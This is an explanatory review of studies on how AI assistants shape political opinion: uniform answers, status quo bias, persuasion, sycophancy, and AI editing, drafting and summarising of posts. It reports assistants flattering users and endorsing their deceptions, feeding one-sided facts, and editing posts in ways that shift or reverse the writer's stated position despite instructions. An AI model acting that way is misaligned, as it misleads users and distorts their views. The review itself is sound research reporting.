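Researchers have several explanations for uniform answers but have not established how much each contributes. One is that companies train their models on overlapping text. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on text written by other models as possible reasons why different companies' models give similar answers, though the companies keep the details secret. Another explanation is that the training text overrepresents dominant languages, cultures and ideologies, as Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review of the research. The tilt towards English-language accounts of other countries fits this explanation well.

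Sourati and colleagues also blame the way models generate text, since predicting the next word favours probable continuations over unusual ones. But prediction alone need not reduce variety. Suppose that, in the training text, 60% of essays about rent control open with housing supply, 30% with tenants' security and 10% with the cost of permits. A model that learned these shares exactly, and picked its openings at random in the same proportions, would lose no variety. Variety is lost because developers usually have the software avoid unlikely words to keep the text coherent. A common setting considers only the most probable options that together make up 90% of the total. In this example, the opening about permits would never appear, the other two would rise to 67% and 33%, and the effective number of openings would fall from about 2.5 to 1.9. Both *Artificial Hivemind* and the study of claims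 used this setting.

Post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant, may also narrow the range of answers. Typically, people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. Raters may prefer answers that feel familiar, and even a slight preference could have a large effect. If 55% of raters preferred a familiar opening, an assistant trained purely to please the average rater would use it every time. Developers normally limit how far the assistant can drift from the raw model, which reduces this effect.

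There is some evidence that training could push an assistant towards one answer even when people have no clear favourite. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers and compared their ratings with those of the models that developers use as automatic judges. The models' ratings matched people's less closely when people considered answers about equally good or disagreed about them. Sourati and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback reduced the variety of models' writing. But all the models in the study of claims had been through some kind of post-training, and the newer ones were still more diverse than the older ones, so post-training evidently doesn't have to narrow the range of answers.

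### Which ideas lose out

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, developed a method for identifying which ideas disappear when AI answers become narrower, and applied it to solutions for climate change. They compared models from eight families before and after post-training, and added several commercial models and one specialised in climate questions. Each of the 29 models answered 64 versions of a question about the best or most promising solution, 50 times per version. Software extracted the key terms from the 92,800 answers and sorted these terms into 48 topics. The researchers could then estimate how post-training changes the odds that an answer mentions each topic, allowing for differences between model families and question wordings.

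The study found that the narrowing affects some solutions more than others, and that specialised models can help preserve a broader range. Its questions encourage narrow answers, since many call for a single best solution in one sentence, and a consistent adviser would give the same reply each time. It also measured the narrowing against the raw model, not against the range of views among people or experts.

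Even so, prominence is worth measuring separately from slant. An assistant could be neutral about every climate policy it mentions and still leave most policies out. Media researchers use the term agenda-setting for the way coverage influences which issues people consider important. Similarly, in the experiment on X's feed, people's priorities shifted but their party loyalties did not change.

Models also seem to understate disagreement when they estimate public opinion. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that models overestimated how worried less concerned groups of Americans are about the climate, and underestimated how worried more concerned groups are. An assistant that described public opinion this way would make Americans seem less divided than they are.

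### A preference for existing policies

In October 2026, several outlets reported that chatbots resist change, based on *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a study by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in the journal *Environmental Research Communications*. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers wrote 24 dilemmas for the main experiment, each about a policy that would help with one goal, such as protecting wildlife, but set back another. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presented each version twice, once as a new proposal and once as a policy already in force. In one pair, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but when the pause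 already existed, it advised against repealing it.

Across 28,800 responses, six chatbots recommended going ahead with about 70% of existing policies but only 34% of new ones. An adviser who considered only costs and benefits would have recommended both at the same rate. The chatbots gave similar advice, with differences between them accounting for only 6.2% of the variation, and two models from 2026 also favoured existing policies. A user who consulted several chatbots would therefore often find the same preference for the status quo.

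Some of this caution may be sensible. A policy's existence is weak evidence that it works, and changing it has drawbacks. The chatbots may instead just tend to answer "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a separate study in which models favoured "no" even when the question was logically equivalent to one where "yes" was the better answer. The human participants did not show this pattern. In the turbine example, a tendency to answer "no" would produce the same result as a preference for existing policies, because "no" means rejecting the pause in one version and keeping it in the other.

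ScholarPeer reports no strong sign of the bias in advice about recipes or home heating. On cars, the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) notes that the models recommended electric vehicles more often to users from Norway, where they are common, than to users from Canada. It also notes that in both countries the models recommended electric vehicles less often than people were already buying them.

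That last comparison also shows how far people can depart from what an assistant would suggest. Norwegians buy electric cars more often than chatbots recommend them, and a voter who gets cautious advice about a new policy may ignore it, argue with it or ask for the case in favour. All these studies measured the text that models produce, not whether reading it changed anyone's views.

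## Do conversations with assistants make people's opinions more alike?

In one experiment, thousands of Americans discussed policy with AI assistants. Their average opinions shifted, but Democrats and Republicans stayed about as far apart as before. In other experiments, assistants told to moderate people's views brought those views closer together, and assistants told to agree with people made their views more extreme. Commentators disagree about which result best predicts the effect of the assistants people normally use, partly because they confuse a shift in average opinion with a change in how far apart opinions are.

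### Moving the average and shrinking the spread

Suppose three residents of Maria's city rate their support for rent control at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and then each of them talks it over with an assistant. These are some possible results:

| What the assistant does | Opinions afterwards | Average | Distance between the outer two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 20, 50, 80 | 50 | 60 |
| Pulls everyone a fifth of the way to 60 | 28, 52, 76 | 52 | 48 |
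| Pushes everyone a fifth further from 50 | 14, 50, 86 | 50 | 72 |
| Moves everyone up by 10 | 30, 60, 90 | 60 | 60 |

A poll that reported only the average would not show the push away from 50. It would also make the uniform 10-point move look like the most important change, although residents disagree exactly as much after it as before.

The pull towards 60 follows a simple formula:

new opinion = old opinion + k × (target − old opinion)

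The target is the view the assistant argues for, and k is the share of the distance to the target that a person moves, here 0.2. If two people have the same target, the distance between them is multiplied by (1 − k), wherever the target lies. A target of 95 would move the residents to 35, 59 and 83, and the outer two would still end up 48 points apart. A heavily slanted assistant can therefore make people just as alike as a neutral one.

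If an assistant adapts to its users, it argues for a different opinion with each of them. Two users move apart only if the opinions it argues for are further apart than the ones they already hold. An assistant that merely repeated each user's opinion back would leave everyone's opinion unchanged, so to drive people apart, it has to argue for something more extreme than what they already believe.

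### The case that assistants pull people together

John Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, 28 March 2026) is a much-shared argument for convergence. Burn-Murdoch says the printing press and TikTok both amplify voices from outside the elite, and he expects assistants to be more like radio and television, which favoured experts. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces his word for this, "technocratising", to an essay Dan Williams published earlier in March. Williams thinks people may accept expert opinion more readily from a chatbot because, unlike a human expert, it doesn't seem to look down on them.

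To test the idea, Burn-Murdoch used 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. According to Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left*, each chatbot discussed each topic several times with users simulated by language models. Half of the simulated users had no political background, and half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He also used YouGov data to account for people choosing their chatbot partly by their politics.

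Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. All four were more moderate than hardliners on either side, even when they had information about the user's politics. Their responses also almost never supported claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

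The inference from chatbots' answers to people's opinions is much weaker. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), reports that Burn-Murdoch estimated each simulated user's final opinion as a weighted average of their starting opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%). This is the formula from the rent example with k fixed at 0.2 in advance. If a chatbot gave everyone the same answer, the formula would shrink the spread of opinions by a fifth, whether or not the answer would change real people's minds.

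Under this formula, even a fairly sycophantic chatbot would make opinions converge. Suppose it favored 60 but gave each resident an answer halfway between 60 and the resident's own opinion, so that it answered 40, 55 and 70. The residents, who started at 20, 50 and 80, would end up closer together at 24, 51 and 78. Users could move apart only if the chatbot's answers varied more than their own opinions did.

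Burn-Murdoch tested chatbots' answers, not changes in users, so his figures cannot show that anyone's opinions would converge. This is the most important objection to his analysis. The figures are still useful evidence of how far chatbots shift their answers towards their users' views. Rosen-Birch is wrong that the analysis ignored sycophancy, since Burn-Murdoch says the results held after accounting for it. Real users might still draw out more flattery than simulated ones.

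*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, also objects that the charts still show two political camps after the chatbots' nudges. The weighting would be enough to explain this, because moving everyone a fifth of the way to the same point still leaves two clusters, slightly closer together. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger also concluded that the survey data accentuated party differences, and that the far-left position in the data was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the "extreme" views that chatbots moderated were ordinary Democratic ones.

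In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, William Brady and Eli Finkel argue that AI will worsen polarisation because of companies' incentives. They write that social media companies polarised people unintentionally, because advertising rewarded whatever kept people on the app. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in early 2026, and flattery is a good way to keep people talking. OpenAI says advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but Brady and Finkel worry that advertising could still affect how the company designs the assistant. Burn-Murdoch expects AI to reduce polarisation, because AI companies compete to offer accurate tools and can be liable for harmful content.

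Both arguments are predictions about companies, and neither is based on measurements of how assistants affect people. Brady and Finkel's analogy also depends on feeds having polarised their users, but the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram did not find this effect over three months. Their most useful point is that the encouraging studies, such as those in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories, used chatbots that researchers had designed to challenge people.

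### What ordinary conversations do to people

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested assistants without any such design. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each person a topic, such as tax reform, energy or ranked-choice voting. Three quarters discussed their topic for about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel. In the policy conversations, the models' only standing instruction was to keep their names and makers secret.

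Hewitt and colleagues compared the results with deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. Four earlier polls had covered the same 65 policy proposals, so they could check whether talking to an assistant changed opinions in the same way as deliberation.

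Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after people discussed policy with assistants. The travel group showed no such pattern. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the assistant had changed their views.

The spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican had fallen by 0.31 in the polls but changed by only 0.03 after the conversations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

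The average opinion can move without people converging if an argument persuades most the people who already agree with it. If the three residents heard good arguments for rent control and moved to 22, 56 and 90, their average would rise by six points, but the outer two would end up eight points further apart.

The difference in spread between the policy and travel groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), so these results don't establish that assistants polarise people. But they are evidence against the idea that an ordinary conversation with an assistant brings the parties together as deliberation does. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be the reason, since an assistant may be more inclined than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

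They also found no reliable difference between the six models' effects on people's opinions, so Burn-Murdoch's contrast between Grok and the others did not appear there. But only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that people's opinions on one question converged after spoken conversations with an AI. In the study, 616 people in the UK gave their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it had not gone far enough) to 10 (it had gone too far). Most of them then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views without AI. In one version of the experiment, the model had no instructions about which side to take.

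Even this neutral version moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", relative to the control group. People who had started out disagreeing with that view moved more. On average, two people who began ten points apart would have ended up a little over one point closer than in the control group. A pull towards a fixed target, with a k of about 0.12, would produce this pattern. Individual reactions varied, so the overall spread may have shrunk by less.

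The model was also better at arguing for one side. It moved people by 0.96 points when told to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, but by only 0.38 when told to argue the opposite. It engaged with the reasons of 83% of the users who disagreed with it in the first case, and only 24% in the second. If assistants generally argue more skilfully for the views they already favour, they will tend to pull people towards those views even when users ask them to argue both sides. But this result comes from one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and one side of this question may simply have more familiar arguments.

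### How far an assistant can push

Assistants can shift opinions much more when they are trying to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models which position to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100 before and after the conversation.

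A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points relative to a control group, and Grok-3 shifted them by 9.1. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect.

| Change | Extra shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Having a conversation instead of reading a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn (open models) | 2.3 |
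| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The amount of information seems to explain much of this. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

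Tailoring arguments to the individual had surprisingly little effect on how persuasive they were. This makes it less likely that assistants will persuade each user with a different argument, and more likely that similar facts will persuade most people. But the researchers chose which position the model argued for. An assistant that supplied many facts for whichever side its user already favoured could push people's opinions further apart.

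UnHerd says Burn-Murdoch cited this study to justify his weighting. For someone who starts at 50, a ten-point shift towards full agreement covers a fifth of the distance, so a k of 0.2 is believable for a model used to persuade people. There is little reason to expect as large a shift from an assistant that is only answering a question.

On social media, many people see an assistant's public replies to somebody else, which is closer to reading a message than to having a conversation. The figures from Hackenburg and colleagues imply that a persuasive message moved people by about seven points. Everyone who opens the thread also reads the same reply, so public replies point readers toward the same position, which private conversations may not do.

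### When the assistant takes the user's side

Sycophancy makes assistants less likely to pull users toward the same opinion, because each user hears support for a different view. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. They studied personal conflicts, though, and models that side with users in those conflicts may not do so on political issues such as immigration.

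The most direct political evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics such as gun control. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased.

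Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but it was the one-sided selection of facts that made attitudes more extreme. This fits the formula, because new arguments for an opinion give someone a reason to take a more extreme position, and praise does not. Maria might be pleased to hear that her post about rent control is insightful, but four new studies on falling construction would do more to make her oppose rent control more strongly.

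The voice study supports the same conclusion. Frantzi and colleagues classified 98% of the neutral conversations as sycophantic, mostly because the model praised users or softened its disagreement, but people's opinions still moved towards the model's view. Sycophancy made people feel that the model agreed with them, but it was not associated with how much their opinions changed. This is a weak test, since only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy. Still, it suggests that an assistant can flatter someone while leading them away from their opinion.

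The chatbots that made people more extreme were set up to be sycophantic, so their effect may be larger than an ordinary assistant's. One experiment outside politics suggests that the difference could be small. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help, and an unmodified chatbot inflated their confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. Greater confidence doesn't necessarily change the spread of opinions, but people who become surer of their opinions will probably be harder to persuade in the next conversation.

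Assistants can also shift toward the user's view during a conversation. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people debate everyday controversies with GPT-4o, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. They told GPT-4o to take the opposite side from each participant. A control group read a single opposing statement instead. The table shows the average size of the change in position, in either direction, on a five-point scale.

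| Group | Change in people | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | none |
| Debated a standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated a chatbot with personal information about them | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated the chatbot changed their opinions only slightly more than those who read a statement, while the model's position shifted considerably towards theirs. In 89 of the 166 debates, the two positions became closer mainly because the model's changed, compared with 36 in which the person's changed more. The model had instructions to disagree, so the position of an assistant without them would presumably shift even sooner. Giving the model personal information seems to have made it more accommodating, which matters for assistants such as Grok that can draw on a user's profile and posts.

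An assistant that never flatters anyone could still produce an echo chamber if people ask it one-sided questions. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) assigned 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as universal health care, with either a conventional or a conversational search engine. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents, with 18 in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral. People who used the conversational system asked more questions that leaned towards their own view. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made this worse.

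With conventional search, a one-sided query can still bring up a headline from the other side. A conversational system combines what it finds into an answer to the question, so the wording of the question may matter more. But a one-sided search doesn't necessarily leave people less informed. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), people researched political topics with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search after the UK general election of July 2024, and both groups' knowledge improved about equally. However, two people can learn the same number of facts without learning the same ones, and the 2024 systems used in the study are several generations old.

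### When opinions converge, and for how long

Opinions seem to converge when an assistant argues for the same position with everyone and has good information to support it, but they move apart when the assistant gives each person facts for their own side. Ordinary assistants do some of both, which may be why their overall effect on how much opinions differ is hard to detect.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested whether a chatbot could deliberately bring people's opinions closer together. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans discussed support for Ukraine with GPT-4o. The model tried to move some of them to the middle of a seven-point scale, using arguments suited to the side they started on. This reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control chatbot. However, the control chatbot was told to validate people's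 opinions and strengthen their confidence, so part of the difference might come from the control group becoming more entrenched.

In the second experiment, on immigration, the chatbot reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points. Human persuaders with a financial incentive did about as well, as did a plain list of the same arguments. The experiment compared participants' answers with their own earlier ones and excluded anyone who had started in the middle, so some participants might have moved towards the middle without any persuasion. Even so, the result suggests that the arguments matter more than having an AI deliver them. The method also requires someone to decide where the middle is. In the Ukraine experiment, it was keeping support at its current level, which is itself a policy position.

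People can also become less hostile without agreeing more. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with chatbots that posed as members of either party. Compared with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party, an agreeing chatbot from the other party reduced affective polarisation by about 11%, and a disagreeing chatbot from their own party reduced it by about 7%. Participants' positions on the issues did not measurably change.

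People tend not to enjoy being challenged, which is a difficulty for any such design. Participants in that experiment found the conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 83 people prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot. Those whose chatbot had opposed them changed their opinions more in the later discussion with another person, but they trusted the chatbot less. Those whose chatbot had supported them used more agreeable language with the other person, so reinforcing people's views doesn't always make them more combative.

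The few studies that followed people for about a month give mixed results:

| Study | What changed at first | About a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with the position GPT-4o argued for | 36% to 42% of the shift remained |
| Walter | Polarisation over Ukraine | The reduction was still statistically significant |
| Kim and colleagues | Hostility between parties and perceived disagreement | Nearly all the effects had disappeared |

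If the pull in the rent example faded to 40% of its original strength, k would fall from 0.2 to 0.08. The residents would then stand at about 23, 51 and 78, with the outer two still five points closer than they were before the conversation. A fading effect could add up if people talked to the same assistant about politics every week, or it could disappear if later conversations, news and friends pulled them in other directions. These follow-ups measured the effects of only one or two conversations, so they do not show which would happen.

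*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper by political scientists, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, because most people will still follow little political news and lasting changes in public opinion are hard to produce. So far, only a small share of people use chatbots for news, which supports the prediction. But it may not hold for people who never ask an assistant about politics but regularly read its replies in other people's threads.

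## What changes when assistants draft, edit or summarise posts?

When nine language models polished people's posts on contested topics, they shifted the opinions expressed, mostly in the same directions, despite instructions to keep the writer's meaning. In other experiments, people who wrote with a slanted assistant moved towards its position, and people who saw an AI summary of a discussion wrote comments that resembled the summary. But in a group chat, people with different opinions mixed more when the assistant's suggestions took account of the others' views.

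An assistant can have these effects on people who never ask it about politics. Maria only wanted better wording for her post about rent control, and her readers were looking for a summary of four hundred replies.

### Editing a post

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured how AI editing affects the opinion in a text. They took Twitter posts and single-sentence arguments from the web on 13 topics, including abortion, feminism, gun control and nuclear energy. They had eight open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna improve the posts and turn the arguments into new posts. The requests were ordinary, such as making a post more engaging, and the models had standing instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

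The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five embedding models compared the text with the average of human texts in favour of the topic and the average of those against it, and the researchers combined the results, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The slant of an edit is the change in this score:

slant = score after editing − score before editing

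If a post against rent control scored 0.30 and its edited version 0.38, the slant would be +0.08. The researchers used equal numbers of posts for and against each topic, so an average slant above or below zero means editing favoured one side.

The models tended to push texts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and away from atheism and the death penalty, according to the summary by Wachter and colleagues. Models from different companies had largely similar slants, perhaps because their training data overlap. Switching to another company's assistant would therefore do little to avoid the slant.

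Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model write a statement of opinion on each topic and scored it in the same way. The correlation between these stated opinions and the slant in editing was 0.41, so the opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in slant. On atheism, the models' own statements were favourable, but their edits tended to push posts against it. A tendency towards upbeat wording might explain this. For example, one sceptical post joked that the crucifixion had started nothing but the Dark Ages, and a model's edited version called the crucifixion "the cornerstone of hope for billions".

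That edit reversed the writer's position. The main results exclude such reversals because few people would post them, but they were common for some topics. The table shows how often two of the models turned a text arguing for one side into a post arguing for the other.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
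|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 26.0% | 1.3% | 14.8% | 1.2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Some reversals look like misread sarcasm. One post called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" and ended with a hashtag about a climate change hoax, and a model turned it into a sincere warning. Others may be scoring errors, since the software put about 18% of the human posts about feminism on the wrong side of the issue. A higher score can also mean that a post states the same view more plainly. For example, a wry post about how wanting a better world "makes me ugly" became a proud declaration of feminism, and its score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

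At the end of July 2026, LinkedIn withdrew the best-known tool of this kind, "enhance your post", and replaced it with a proofreader that is meant to preserve the user's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). People can still paste in text from other assistants, and evidently do. The detection company Pangram flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts as entirely AI-generated.

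### How readers see the edited version

Software scores can't show whether readers would notice any of this, but Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked readers directly in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph, based on the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or full text. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, usually slightly. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

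Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry. Readers also found the AI text 23.4 points more informative. The three models distorted readers' impressions by almost the same amount on average, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions on any scale.

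The writers also came across as more alike. Readers' ratings varied less for the AI versions on 22 of the 29 qualities in the study. AI made people whose own paragraphs sounded unsure seem 18 points more confident, but added less than 3 points for those who already sounded confident. If AI makes a hesitant supporter of rent control sound more confident, other people lose a sign that the question is difficult.

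An assistant could make people look both more extreme and more alike if it gave everyone the same assured tone while moving supporters and opponents further from the middle. The average slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues measure wouldn't show that movement, because shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

Röttger and colleagues also tested whether the distortions affect readers' own opinions, in a study with 7,996 new readers. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. This advantage was 2.9 points for the most distorted paragraphs and not reliably present for the least distorted. The distorted paragraphs may also have contained better arguments, so the study doesn't prove that their more confident tone persuaded readers.

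### Drafting with a slanted assistant

An assistant that suggests text while someone is writing can also change what the writer thinks. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans answered a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others used GPT-3, which offered a continuation whenever they paused. Without telling them, the researchers had set it to suggest text arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

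People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Participants with an assistant still did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and accepted only 11.5% of sentences whole. Few noticed the slant, and even among people who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

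*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several members of the earlier team. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in education while GPT-3.5 suggested arguments in favour. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions also shifted among the 30% or so who accepted no suggestions.

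Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the effect. People might adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or the suggested arguments might come to mind more easily later. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these two explanations.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used a slanted GPT-4 moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions didn't change. Neither warning some participants about the slant before they wrote nor telling others immediately afterwards reduced the shift. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced,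 according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

These experiments show that a strong slant can shift people's opinions without their noticing. They are weaker evidence about ordinary assistants, because the researchers deliberately made the slant strong. In the 2023 study, 86% of the complete sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the chosen side. A tool that improves posts and has a much smaller slant might have no measurable effect on its user's opinion, or a small one that grows with daily use. The experiments measured opinions only soon after the writing, so they did not test whether an effect grows over time.

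As with conversations, the average opinion can shift without people's views becoming more alike. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so their views may also have shifted less than those of people who already agreed.

### Four AI tools in a live discussion

Writing alone for a researcher is quite unlike arguing with other people online. Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, built a discussion site resembling Reddit and put 680 Americans into groups of five. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three subjects: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI. The others had one of four tools based on GPT-4o:

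- a chat assistant beside the discussion
- ideas for starting a conversation
- feedback on draft comments
- ready-made replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral

All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, the average comment grew from about 19 words to 29. The conversation starters also spread the comments more evenly among the five members, which could bring in people who would otherwise stay silent.

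But none of the tools clearly made the discussion better for its readers. People gave more dislikes in every AI condition, and they rated comments as less informative and lower in quality when their group had the chat assistant or the conversation starters. They also found replies to their own comments less valuable, except in groups with ready-made replies. Møller and colleagues argue that AI text lowered the quality of the conversation that followed, even among people who weren't using the tools. People often described other users' AI text as robotic or generic.

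People's choices among the ready-made replies give a hint about diversity. The tool always offered one reply of each kind, but people chose agreement 49% of the time and disagreement 21%. They chose agreement more often for basic income (51%) than for pets (43%), so the tool produced the least open disagreement where an argument would have been most useful. But people may be just as agreeable when they write unaided. The experiment measured the number of comments and how people felt about them, but not the number of distinct arguments in each discussion.

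### Summarising a thread

Summaries influence people before they start to write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on simulated social media. AI summaries improved the quality of people's comments without systematically making them more toxic or negative. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments became closer in meaning to the summaries.

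Some of that closeness may be harmless, since people who understand a discussion will write more relevant comments. That would also fit the improvement in quality. The result doesn't show whether the comments contain fewer distinct arguments.

If they do, lower engagement would make the loss worse. Suppose that one comment in twenty under Maria's post would normally mention the cost of permits. With 40 comments, there is an 87% chance that at least one mentions it. If a summary halves the number of comments, the chance falls to 64%. If the summary also leaves out permits, and later commenters become half as likely to think of them, it falls to 40%. In this invented example, two moderate effects together leave a less common argument out of most threads.

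The format of a summary also affects how readers respond to a discussion. *Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of summary in an experiment with 144 people. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Summaries that described the discussion in words made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

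Neither summary format is clearly better. Percentages show how opinion is divided among commenters, but readers may mistake this for public opinion. A description protects readers from being swayed by the majority, but it can give a false impression of the thread and may make them less open to good arguments in it.

A summary can also favour one side of an issue. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on publicly debated issues, some with an AI summary at the top. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its position than those who saw none. The study tested search pages, but summaries above social media threads appear in a similar position.

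### Suggestions that take account of other people

An AI assistant can draft a message from one person's point of view or take the whole conversation into account. *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) compared these approaches by having 557 Americans discuss controversial political topics across 60 online chat sessions. Each session began with several groups of two to four people and had four three-minute rounds. After each round, people could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

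In a third of the sessions, people wrote all their own messages. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages that expressed the user's stance. In the rest, its suggestions also used the other group members' opinions to find common ground. People could send a suggestion with one click, and they left 96% of the ones they used unchanged.

The researchers measured mixing using assortativity, which is 1 when people are grouped only with others of the same stance, about 0 when grouping is unrelated to stance, and negative when people mostly join their opponents. Assortativity fell by 0.135 in the sessions where suggestions took account of others, and stayed level or rose slightly in the sessions without AI.

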